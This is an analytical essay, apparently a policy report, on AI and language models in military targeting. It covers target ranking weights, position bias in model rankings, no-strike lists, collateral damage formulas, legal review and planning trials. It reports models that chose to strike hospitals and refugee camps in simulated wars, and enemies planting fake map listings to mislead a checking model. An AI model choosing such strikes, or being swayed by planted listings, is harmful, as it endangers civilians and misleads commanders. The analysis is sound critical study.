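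Two civilian sites remain among the 942 files without a flag. The chance that an unflagged target is civilian has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%. But if staff treat the missing flag as confirmation and stop looking, those two sites get less scrutiny than they would have before. Some users at Central Command reportedly made this mistake with a system that may not have been checking for stale records.

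The sites a model misses will also tend to be the hardest to find. Shajareh Tayyebeh had a website and painted walls. A village clinic that opened last month may have neither, and a family sheltering in an empty warehouse will not be in any directory, so there is no document about them for a model to retrieve. Finding them takes new information, such as a recent image, drone footage of who goes in and out, or a call to someone who knows the town.

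Evidence of civilian use can mislead as well. A web page may describe a school that closed five years ago, and an enemy who knows that software reads public maps can register a fake kindergarten at the site of an ammunition store. Judging such a listing means weighing who posted it, when and why, and then whether the building contributes to military action today. A model can set out these considerations and draft an answer, which may be right. But that answer would still be based on the records, and the validating board needs to know whether the records match what is at the site now.

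For the depot, a usable confirmation might be a short signed entry: "Viewed imagery of 26 February. Northern building has its own fence and gate, and an ambulance outside. Not part of the depot." It gives the date of the imagery and what the officer saw, so a colleague can open the same image and disagree. The model may help most by listing everything that suggests civilians use the building before the officer looks. The analysts who re-checked Minab after 2019 had an entry that described a naval facility, and as far as anyone has reported, nobody had asked them to consider whether the site was a school.

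## Turning objectives into a ranked target list

After validation, the depot's rank among all validated targets determines whether it falls above the cut line. That rank is supposed to follow from the commander's objectives, but the objectives alone are not enough to set it.

### From an objective to a score

In the invented campaign, the commander wants the enemy's forward brigades short of fuel within two weeks. To rank targets against this objective, staff must turn it into questions whose answers differ from target to target, such as how soon a strike would reduce the fuel that reaches the brigades, and how long the enemy would need to repair the damage or work around it. If the commander also wants civilian harm kept low, staff add a question about that. Analysts score each target on each question, and someone assigns each question a weight. A target's total is the sum of its scores,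 each multiplied by the question's weight.

Here are five invented targets, all validated, with scores from 0 to 10. A high civilian safety score means analysts expect little harm to civilians. The "fast" total weights speed at 0.7, lasting effect at 0.2 and civilian safety at 0.1. The "lasting" total weights them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Target | Speed | Lasting effect | Civilian safety | "Fast" total (rank) | "Lasting" total (rank) |
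|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel depot | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 (1) | 5.0 (5) |
| Tanker truck park | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7.0 (2) | 5.5 (4) |
| Pipeline pumping station | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.3 (3) | 6.9 (2) |
| Rail bridge | 5 | 9 | 6 | 5.9 (4) | 7.3 (1) |
| Refinery | 3 | 10 | 2 | 4.3 (5) | 6.2 (3) |

If there are aircraft for two targets tonight, they go to the depot and the truck park under the fast weights, but to the bridge and the pumping station under the lasting weights. The depot drops from first to last although nothing about it has changed. Both sets of weights are reasonable readings of the objective, because the two-week deadline is short but the brigades will still be there after it passes.

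Each of the five beats every other on at least one question. Choosing among such options requires a preference, as Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. In this example, each of the five would rank first under some set of weights. Whoever sets the weights therefore chooses the targets, and a commander who approves the list without seeing the weights is approving that person's choice.

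Adding up scores also lets a high score for speed offset a terrible one for civilian safety. Staff have to remove unlawful targets before scoring, because a low score may not keep them off the list. Adding scores can keep a balanced option from ranking first, too. Boresta and colleagues compared eleven plans for a hospital emergency department. None was worse than another on both waiting time and opening hours, but four could not rank first under any fixed weights.

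A board that ranks targets by discussion, without arithmetic, also applies weights to its objectives, but nobody can see them afterwards. Boresta and colleagues note that planners in healthcare and other fields often choose weights informally and then treat them as fixed.

### Asking a model to prioritise

In March 2026, a US defence official described to MIT Technology Review how staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets, ask it to prioritise them, and then check the result. The official offered this as an example of what was possible and would not say whether the military was already doing it. The main evidence that it was comes from anonymous sources who had told The Washington Post days earlier that Maven and Claude ranked targets in Iran.

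The weak point in the official's example is the checking. Suppose a model is told only to prioritise the five targets, and it puts the bridge first. An officer confirms that the bridge carries fuel trains and that repairs would take months, so she approves the list. She would also have approved a list with the depot first, because the facts are the same in both. The two lists differ in how much weight they give to speed, and nobody told the model what weight to use. She can ask the model for its reasons, but its explanation may not match whatever produced the ranking.

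Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and a priority order will invite too much deference. A ranking seems especially likely to invite it, since it looks like the result of a calculation even if it isn't.

A prompt can at least make the weights visible. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that has a decision-maker compare criteria two at a time, on a scale from 1 to 9, and calculates weights from the answers. One of its prompts tells the model to identify three to five criteria, weight them this way and then rank the options. The model still picks the criteria and the weights, but a commander could see them and object, for example, to a weight of 0.5 for lasting effect.

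Weights can be written down and still not be worth using. Boresta and colleagues asked language models to play hospital stakeholders and choose between pairs of emergency department plans. The choices depended largely on which plan came first in the prompt. Accounting for the plans' waiting times and opening hours predicted the choices clearly better than order alone for only two of the six combinations of model and role. In another experiment, models playing different clinic staff rated how much each criterion mattered and then discussed their ratings. The discussion sometimes erased or reversed the differences between roles, while plain averaging preserved them. A headquarters that had one AI agent represent the air component and another the ground component might get an agreement that reflects neither component's priorities. The researchers ran Qwen3.5 models on their own machines, so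 larger models may do better, but improvement is hard to demonstrate because there is no correct answer to test a preference against.

### How stable the order is

A target list is a set, so it should not matter which target someone pasted in first. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) describes a simple test: shuffle the list, ask for a ranking again and measure how far the rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

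tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, ran the test with three small open models that ranked films and books. They shuffled each list of 25 items 20 times and removed all other sources of randomness. The average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70. A list of 25 has 300 pairs, so two rankings of the same items disagreed, on average, about the order of roughly 45 to 63 pairs.

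Much stronger models still show some of this, at least when they choose a single answer from several. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave GPT-6.1 Sol 1,700 exam questions and then reversed the order of the answer options. The model changed its choice on 170 of them, but its score barely moved because 56 right answers became wrong and 62 wrong ones became right. Some of those changes might have happened even if the options had stayed in the same order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) rules that out for another model, GPT-6 Luna, which gave identical answers to identical requests but changed 13.2% of its answers when the options were shuffled. Exam questions have correct answers, whereas the bridge and the depot are close rivals, and I expect close calls to change more often.

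Staff may never notice any bias caused by the order in which they paste nominations. If they always paste the air component's first, the list will come out the same each time, and the bias will favour or penalise the same component's targets every night.

The other entries on a list can also affect how a model ranks two items. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), a Qwen model ranked a hand injury above ringing in the ear when it ordered ten medical complaints, but picked the ringing 199 times out of 200 when asked to choose between only those two. The remaining targets on a list could similarly change places after a strike removes one. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier findings that the wording of a prompt affects the result.

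Comparing targets two at a time shortens the prompt but can produce circular preferences. A model may choose the depot over the bridge, the bridge over the truck park, and the truck park over the depot. No ranked list can match all three choices, so which target comes first depends on how the software breaks the circle. Pokharel and colleagues counted such circles when models ranked homeless households and emergency patients, and separately measured whether repeated runs agreed. Of the three models, Llama had the fewest circles while Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run, so a staff that tested only one of these properties could easily pick the wrong model.

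Some methods partly fix this problem. When Bito and colleagues combined three shuffled runs, tau rose to between 0.72 and 0.80. The method proposed in *Consider, Then Choose* stopped shuffling from changing any answers, with no loss of accuracy. For high-stakes decisions, *Maya a1* (2026) recommends either shuffling the options and taking a vote or recording the order used. But agreement across orders does not prove that a choice is good, since Song and colleagues found that Jev, a model built specifically for choosing among options, was often wrong even when it gave the same answer in all eight orders.

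It would be simpler not to have the language model do the ordering. With fixed scores and weights, a spreadsheet produces the same ranking whatever order the targets are listed in, and it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The model can propose the scores, with a source for each, and the commander can set the weights. Software can also show how much the ranking depends on those weights. *HugSelect* (2026), a tool for choosing among AI models, varies its weights by 20% in each direction and shows users whether the top choice changes. In the invented example, no such variation changes the first two places under the fast weights. Under the lasting weights, lowering the weight for lasting effect by 20% and raising the weight for civilian safety by 20% puts the pumping station ahead of the bridge, so the commander should know that the choice is close.

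### What the order does to its readers

The order of a list can influence people even when they check every entry, because they start at the top. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) cites research by Apathy and colleagues that found physicians tend to handle patients' messages in the order they appear. Reviewing targets is different from answering patients, but officers and doctors both have more to read than time allows. If a board can examine 60 files before the deadline and the list has 100, the last 40 will get little or no attention.

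A target's importance is a poor guide to how soon it should be checked for risks to civilians. A refinery may rank last and still have a new housing block beside it. Staff could keep the strike ranking but give reviewers a separate queue that starts with the targets that have the oldest imagery and the least information on file. A model could help sort that queue, and a sorting mistake would do less harm as long as someone still opened every file before a strike.

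### The demand for more targets

A ranking only compares the targets still on the list, so a commander who sees only that a target ranks first can't tell whether the good targets are gone. Once the depot and the truck park have burned, the pumping station ranks first under the fast weights, then the bridge, and within days the refinery, with a score of 4.3.

In a war, prepared target lists run down after about two weeks, according to the former senior official who spoke to Defense One, and commanders then ask, "Well, how fast can you generate targets?" The same article reports that an Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Vendors and commands are nevertheless working to generate targets faster. Tucker (2026) reports on one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Kane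 and Chaudhry cite the book *Project Maven* for a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day.

Israel's military is the clearest public example of one that increased its supply of targets. Its Habsora system, or the Gospel, combines intelligence from many databases and recommends buildings and other sites to analysts. Neither the military nor its critics describe it as a language model. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which quotes that interview, relies on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. According to its sources, the air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. In late 2023 it did not run out, and the military counted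 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) put the total above 22,000 by mid-December.

Kochavi's two figures compare a quiet period with a war, and the army had also created a targets division with hundreds of staff, so the more than 700-fold difference between them does not measure the system's speed alone. The definition of a worthwhile target seems to have changed too. A security official told +972 Magazine that the army had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing in earlier wars. Including such targets would lengthen any list, with or without AI, and a fast system makes it practical to act on the longer list. One source from the targets division said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Analysts judged this way have more reason to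 approve a doubtful suggestion than to reject it.

The military disputes much of this. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) states that Habsora only suggests objects for an analyst to examine and does not generate targets on its own. It says the analyst must check the basis of each suggestion independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. In November 2023, however, the military's spokesperson had said that Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The two statements are compatible if "target" meant a suggestion in one and an approved entry in the other. The military has not published how long analysts spend on a suggestion or how many they reject, and without those figures the public rules do not settle the matter.

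The military also told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. Even if both claims are true, total deaths could still have risen, because the number of strikes also rose. *Beyond The Headlines*, a 2024 commentary, argues that criticism of the Gospel rests partly on misunderstandings of how militaries function. The commentary is right that a suggestion has to pass through people before it becomes a strike. But those people work for the organisation that wants the targets, and the +972 testimony describes the pressure on them.

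### The case for a ranking aid

Scarcity is the best argument for these tools. If there are aircraft for only two of five targets, someone has to leave three for later, with or without a model. Task & Purpose reports that the retired general Joseph Votel favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. For example, a model could find a report that the bridge is already closed for repairs, which a tired planner might never reach.

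Rankings also need to be consistent. If the day shift prefers speed and the night shift prefers lasting effect, the first will hit the depot and the truck park, the second will hit the bridge and the pumping station, and they will never carry out either plan properly. Written weights prevent this. Hospitals similarly use the Emergency Severity Index to sort patients into five levels, so that their place in the queue depends less on who is on duty. But a method can be consistent and still wrong. Pokharel and colleagues describe a scoring tool that US communities used for years to decide which homeless households got help first. It has since fallen out of favour, and critics of such instruments have documented racial bias and weak predictions.

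David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, similarly said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, in a post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). A ranking can meet both standards and still determine most of what happens, because the commander decides only on the targets that reached the top. To keep control of the choice, the commander has to set two things before seeing the list: the weights used to rank targets and the minimum score a target needs before aircraft are sent to hit it, even if they have no other targets.

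## Checking protected sites, the law and expected civilian harm

Three checks can take a target off the list or change how forces attack it, regardless of how the commander ranks it. Staff compare the target with the no-strike list, estimate the harm an attack would do to nearby civilians, and ask a lawyer to review it. Staff start these checks during target development and repeat them as the facts change.

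### How a clinic gets onto the no-strike list

The most detailed public description of the first two checks is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Defense Daily reports that commands now use a classified successor, so some details may have changed.

A command starts its no-strike list by searching MIDB, the central target database, for function codes such as those for hospitals, schools, mosques, embassies, dams and refugee camps. Staff then add sites that the search missed. Other government departments, allies and anyone else with an interest can report a site by phone, email or fax, or in person. A good report gives the site's name, coordinates and outline and, if known, how many people work there and when. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises checks on new entries. Typical errors include two numbers for one building, a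 wrong function code, and coordinates that mark the middle of a city.

The search finds a school only if someone has coded it as a school. In Minab the database listed the school as military, so the search would have missed it. Staff must also compare the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changes. That comparison would probably have found no conflict in Minab, because both lists draw on the same incorrect database record.

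Outside reports can fill such gaps, but unevenly. An international aid group may know whom to call, but the head of a school in a hostile country probably doesn't, and may have good reasons not to send the school's coordinates to the US military. Analysts also begin their search for protected sites near planned targets. Where no target list exists, they start with the capital and work down by population, leaving towns of fewer than 20,000 people until last.

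Adding a site to the list is easier than removing one. A command may list a site that seems at risk before anyone has verified it. Normally, only the combatant commander, who heads the regional headquarters, or a designated officer can remove a site, and the command must record the date and the reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make exceptions when the enemy is firing on troops from the site, or when intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait. Under these rules, staff are more likely to protect a warehouse by mistake than to leave a clinic open to attack.

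### Estimating the harm around a target

To begin a collateral damage estimate, an analyst draws a circle around the target to mark where a weapon could do unacceptable harm, then looks for civilians or protected objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves up a level and uses a more precise calculation, which usually comes with restrictions on the attack.

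| Level | What the analyst assumes or calculates |
|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory |
| 2 | A radius for precision-guided weapons in general |
| 3 | A radius for the weapon and fuze that planners have chosen |
| 4 | A smaller radius, usually for a warhead that bursts underground or inside the target, adjusted for how neighbouring buildings are built |
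| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties |

At the first three levels, the radius marks where an unprotected person standing in the open would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Some targets must go to level 5 whatever the radius shows, including any that also serve civilians. The formula at that level is short:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

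Suppose the clinic beside the fuel depot has 6,000 square feet of floor, half of it within the radius of a bomb aimed at the nearest southern tank. Reference tables for the region list ten people per 1,000 square feet in a clinic by day and two by night. For a building in the outer half of the radius, the casualty factor is 0.25. The estimate is 3 × 10 × 0.25 = 7.5 casualties by day and 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 by night, which the analyst rounds up to 8 and 2. If the limit for this campaign is 5, the estimate counts as low only if forces attack at night.

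Suppose planners aim at the northern tank, which puts the clinic in the inner half of the radius, where the casualty factor is 1. Even with the same floor area affected, the estimate rises to 30 by day and 6 by night. Both exceed the limit, so the estimate is "high" and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it.

The 2015 method called this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research by Gregory McNeal cited in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). Defense Daily reports that US doctrine dropped the value in 2018, although orders for a particular theatre can still limit what a commander may approve. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who once advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number nothing forces commanders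 to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimates are rigorous.

A language model could improve the inputs by reading public web pages in other languages, which staff may not have time to do. The table's night figure assumes a nearly empty clinic. If the aid group's website mentions an overnight ward, and 48 people sleep there, the density is eight people per 1,000 square feet and the night estimate for the southern tank rises to 6. The attack would then exceed the limit at any time of day, and the decision would move to Washington.

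Even with better inputs, the method would miss some civilian harm. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians, and it assumes that weapons work as designed. It also excludes secondary explosions because analysts cannot forecast them consistently. This is a serious omission for a fuel depot, where the burning tanks may do more harm than the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders never to treat the result as a precise casualty count. Defense Daily also quotes an argument for checking whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low. Correcting such a bias would give commanders more freedom if the estimates had been too high and protect civilians if they had been too low.

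According to the Joint Chiefs, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, an error the formula does not cover. The analyst who prepares the estimate has to confirm that someone has identified the target, but does not have to identify it again. The 2015 rules require imagery less than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change, so someone should look at a recent picture of the area. But that person is looking for civilians around the target, and may not check whether the target itself is a school.

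### Why legal review has no formula

A model can look up the answers to some of a lawyer's questions. Suppose a report claims that the enemy stores fuel drums in a clinic's back room. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital that the enemy misuses loses its protection only after the enemy has ignored a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A model can retrieve that rule and search the file for a warning. If it finds none, the lawyer can ask whether one was given.

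A model can also list the date of each image and of the last observation. Just Security argues that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires at least reasonably current data. Years-old data is hard to defend for a fixed site that anyone can see in commercial satellite images.

Judging the proportionality of the night attack on the southern tanks means weighing an estimated two civilian casualties against a fuel shortage in the enemy's forward brigades that may last two weeks. The law provides no common measure for days of shortage and civilian casualties, so the lawyer can't subtract one from the other. The military value of the shortage also depends on the commander's plans. It may be decisive just before an enemy offensive but matter little if a ceasefire is about to start.

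The casualty limit determines who makes the decision. It can't determine whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, because it takes no account of the military advantage. Killing two civilians to destroy one broken-down truck could be excessive even though the estimate is below the limit of 5, and an attack with an estimate of 8 could be lawful if it stopped an assault on a city.

If an officer asks a language model whether two civilian deaths would be excessive, it will probably give an answer with sensible reasons. That answer implies an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage that no commander chose. Commanders' own judgments also imply such a rate, which may vary with mood and fatigue. There is no correct answer against which to measure judgments of proportionality, so it is hard to argue that humans make them more accurately. The better reason to leave the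 decision with the commander is that the law places the duty there. Drinkall quotes the law professor Marco Sassoli's point that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law".

A model could still help by finding comparable past attacks and showing what commanders expected and decided. The lawyer would have to treat those cases as information, not as a fixed scale of how many civilian deaths a target justifies, because a commander who accepted two deaths to destroy a depot last month may have been wrong.

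### What models chose in simulated wars

Drinkall tested how language models choose targets when no person weighs the harm. The experiment used the general-purpose models GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 from Google and Llama 3.1 from Meta. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries in an air war over 14 turns. The countries had no real names, but each had a role, such as a state that wants to overturn the existing order. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a menu of 30 that included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Software summarised the results for the next turn. Each model ran the simulation 30 times, ten times each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

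Five of the strikes hit military targets. Five hit dual-use targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians: a bridge, a telecoms hub, a power plant, a port and a railway station. The last five hit civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. These numbers ranged from 5 for the bridge to 221 for the city.

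| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Each simulation involves 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions each over 14 turns. Choosing actions at random would produce 42 civilian strikes on average, and by that comparison all three models mostly avoided them. But a military adviser who recommended bombing a hospital even once in a simulated war would be dismissed.

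Gemini's average of 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation comes from 27 strikes in about five simulations, and Llama's 3.47 comes from about 104 strikes in about twenty. Both models therefore made roughly five civilian strikes in each simulation where they made any. On these small numbers, the models differed in how often they started attacking civilian sites, but much less in how many strikes followed. The expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike also rose during the wars, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model on one decision at a time would miss both patterns.

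Only Gemini and Llama differed by a statistically reliable margin in the number of civilian strikes. Llama's simulations were reliably more likely than those of either other model to include at least one. The models did not differ reliably on dual-use strikes, which are often lawful but need a careful assessment of civilian harm. Region made little difference overall, although Gemini chose 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

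Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged aggression, since half the options were strikes. The casualty values are rough, and no human players took the same test, so the models' choices can't be compared with those of officers. The options also named their targets, such as "hospital", so the experiment measured whether models would choose to attack civilians, not whether they could recognise them. A model that never chose the hospital could still have approved a strike on the school in Minab, because the file described it as a naval facility.

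Developers have since replaced all three models, and OpenAI's are now in the GPT-6 series. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the method would work on any model. The differences between models also matter to buyers. Scale AI, a US contractor, adapted a version of Llama 3 for military planning, and Drinkall thinks it plausible that a model's tendencies survive such retraining. Running the adapted model through the same wars would be an easy way to check. Drinkall also describes a simpler test, in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals. This kind of test covers flagrant orders but not gradual escalation.

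### A model that can only stop a strike

Drinkall's models could order attacks, but a model could instead be allowed only to pause a strike or take a target off the list, not to nominate or rank targets. Before each attack, it would search maps, local websites and new imagery for signs of civilian use. If it found a school's website at the coordinates of a supposed barracks, it would pause the strike until someone had checked.

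These checks are the strongest case for using language models in targeting. A false alarm from a model usually causes a delay, whereas wrongly nominating a target can kill people. The model can also search sources outside the target database, so it can find errors shared by everyone who relies on that database. Unlike human reviewers, it can work as fast as the tools that generate targets. There is also a legal argument for these checks, because a commander who skipped a search that takes a minute will struggle to claim it was infeasible.

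*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy that called for real-time mapping of where civilians are before an attack and a deeper analysis of the risks to them. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. A model could do some of the reading that such mapping requires, but someone would still need to collect the imagery.

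Maven has gained part of this function since the Minab strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. Officials say Maven does not remove targets by itself, so it is a weaker safeguard than a model that can stop a strike.

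Torpey cites a person familiar with the work who says the new features have already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't tell how well the features work because they don't know how many anomalies the features missed or how many false alarms they raised.

### When the stop signal fails

A model that can only stop strikes can still make things worse if people check less carefully once it is in use. Suppose a target list includes ten civilian sites, and a team of specialists would find 60% of them while a model would find 80%. On average, the team alone would miss four sites and the model alone would miss two. If their misses are independent, the two together would miss 0.8. A command that replaces the team with the model therefore misses fewer sites than before, but two and a half times as many as it would if it used both.

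In *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, Zhang (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon was already using AI in place of the civilian-harm staff it had cut. Staff can also become less attentive even if none are cut. Before Minab, some Maven users reportedly expected warnings that the system may not have been able to give. Now that Maven gives some warnings, users have more reason to treat the absence of one as clearance.

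The screen could help prevent that mistake by listing what the model searched instead of showing nothing. For example, it could display "Maps and Persian-language websites: no sign of civilian use. Latest image: 14 months old. No information on who enters the building." An officer who reads that knows to request a newer image and information on who enters the building, gaps that a green tick would not show.

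A model can also give too many warnings. Suppose again that it finds eight of the ten civilian sites on a list of 1,000 targets. If it flags 30% of the valid targets instead of 5%, analysts get 305 warnings instead of 58, about 37 false for every real one. Twenty people spending two hours on each warning would need two and a half days to check them all. An officer who has dismissed thirty false alarms in a row will probably look less carefully at the next. In Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their target data was out of date.

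Analysts can settle specific warnings faster than general ones. "A map lists a girls' school here, and this image shows a playground" comes with evidence that an analyst can check in a minute, while "This record is old" applies to half the database. The model could pause a strike for specific warnings and use general ones only to sort files.

Wrongly removing a target can also lead to civilian deaths. Suppose the commander prefers targets with a lasting effect, and tonight's aircraft can strike the top two, the rail bridge and the pumping station. The model mistakenly places a shrine from a map on the bridge and removes the bridge from the list, though the shrine was never in danger. The refinery ranks next and replaces the bridge, which endangers a few hundred people in the new housing block beside the refinery. An enemy could cause the same substitution on purpose by adding false listings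 to public maps.

For this reason the model should pause a strike and leave removing the target to a person, who can also see what would replace it. A strike on a depot can wait until tomorrow, but if the target is a convoy five minutes from a tunnel, a ten-minute pause cancels the strike. For moving targets, a prominent warning to whoever must approve the strike may be the most a model can usefully add.

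Someone must also be able to lift a pause, or commanders will switch the model off. The no-strike list is a precedent, since removing an entry already requires a senior officer, a date and a reason. The rule has no effect if one click can lift a hundred pauses at once.

When the warning is right, staff still have to correct the record. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven cannot change the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who confirms that the northern building is a clinic and takes it off tonight's list must also get the database entry changed, or the next headquarters to open the file will still see the building listed as a warehouse.

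## Comparing options, matching weapons and planning missions

Once the depot has passed its checks, planners decide what the attack should do to it, which weapon and aircraft to use, and how the mission fits with the day's other flights. Software can check much of this work because it involves questions with definite answers, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel for its route. Software can't check the choice between whole plans in the same way, and a language model's suggestions are hardest to judge there.

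### The 72-hour air plan

Planners begin with the effect the commander wants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the right weapon for a building depends on whether the commander wants it temporarily out of use, permanently out of use, or emptied of its contents. At the depot, wrecking the pumps would hold up deliveries until the enemy replaced the pumps, while burning the tanks would also destroy the fuel. Planners then look for an aircraft that can carry the weapon past the local air defences, and find it a crew, a tanker and perhaps an escort. Often the best match is not available, so they repeat the process.

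US joint forces plan air missions in a cycle that starts 72 hours before the day of flying. Staff agree the target list between 60 and 36 hours before, match weapons and assign aircraft between 48 and 18 hours before, and then have six hours to write the orders. The timeline dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET researchers repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks frustrated because he could not move a few dozen known targets into the next day's plan. Adding one target late means taking an aircraft off another mission. That changes which tanker refuels the aircraft, and may leave a third flight short of fuel.

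Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to match weapons to targets reliably, and should only gather the information that experienced planners need. They are more optimistic about mission planning, because assigning aircraft, crews and tankers to hundreds of missions is much like delivering parcels, which FedEx and UPS schedule every day with proven algorithms. They expect automation to shorten that step from 12–18 hours to a few hours, most of it spent on review. No such system exists yet, and they consider the data a harder problem than the software. Much of the data sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides, where copies become inconsistent. A planner with an old copy of the target list could send aircraft to a place that is now on the no-strike list.

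### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

Here is an invented case with three flights and three targets. Each number is a flight's chance of success, given its weapons, its fuel and the defences on its route.

| | Fuel depot | Rail bridge | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Flight B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Flight C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A planner in a hurry might take the best pairing first and send A to the depot. C then goes to the pumping station, which leaves B with the bridge, for an average of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 successful strikes. Sending A to the bridge, B to the depot and C to the pumping station raises the average to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2 successful strikes. Three flights allow only six plans, so anyone can check them all, but twenty flights and twenty targets allow more than two billion billion. Optimisation software can find the best plan without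 trying each one, and can prove that no better plan exists under the rules it was given.

A plan that a language model writes directly has no such proof. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, noted that models tended to struggle with distances and counting. Wilcox and Metcalf report similar weaknesses in a more recent Army War College experiment. Current models are far better at mathematics, but they would still do best to pass scheduling problems to a solver.

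The model is useful before and after that calculation. If a planner types "no tanker for B before midnight", the model can turn the sentence into a rule. Without a tanker, B cannot reach the depot, and the best total falls to 1.8. If the planner asks why A isn't going to the depot, the software can force that pairing and solve again, and the model can report the loss of 0.4. Anyone can repeat that calculation, which makes it a better explanation than a model's account of its own reasoning.

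Errors are most likely in the translation. "No tanker for B before midnight" might mean that B flies without one or that B waits. If the model picks the wrong meaning, the solver will solve the wrong problem, so the screen should show each rule in plain words before anyone relies on the result. The sum also gives the three targets equal value. If they aren't equally valuable, the commander has to set the weights.

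Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco likewise propose narrow uses for language models. The main air tasking order has a rigid format that existing software can fill in. The special instructions that go with it are often in prose, so a language model could draft them and prepare versions that leave out what partner nations are not allowed to see.

### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has tested planning tools in two-week trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams built prototypes for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during an operation. The first trial, described in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), included one in-house team and four companies, and the next two each included one in-house team and six companies.

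| Trial in 2025 | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors about equal |
| DASH 2, July | Match a weapon system to a target | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy about equal, according to the Air Force |
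| DASH 3, September | Produce whole courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% workable for people, 97% for the best tool |

In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through similar scenarios first without the tools and then with them, so practice may account for part of the gain.

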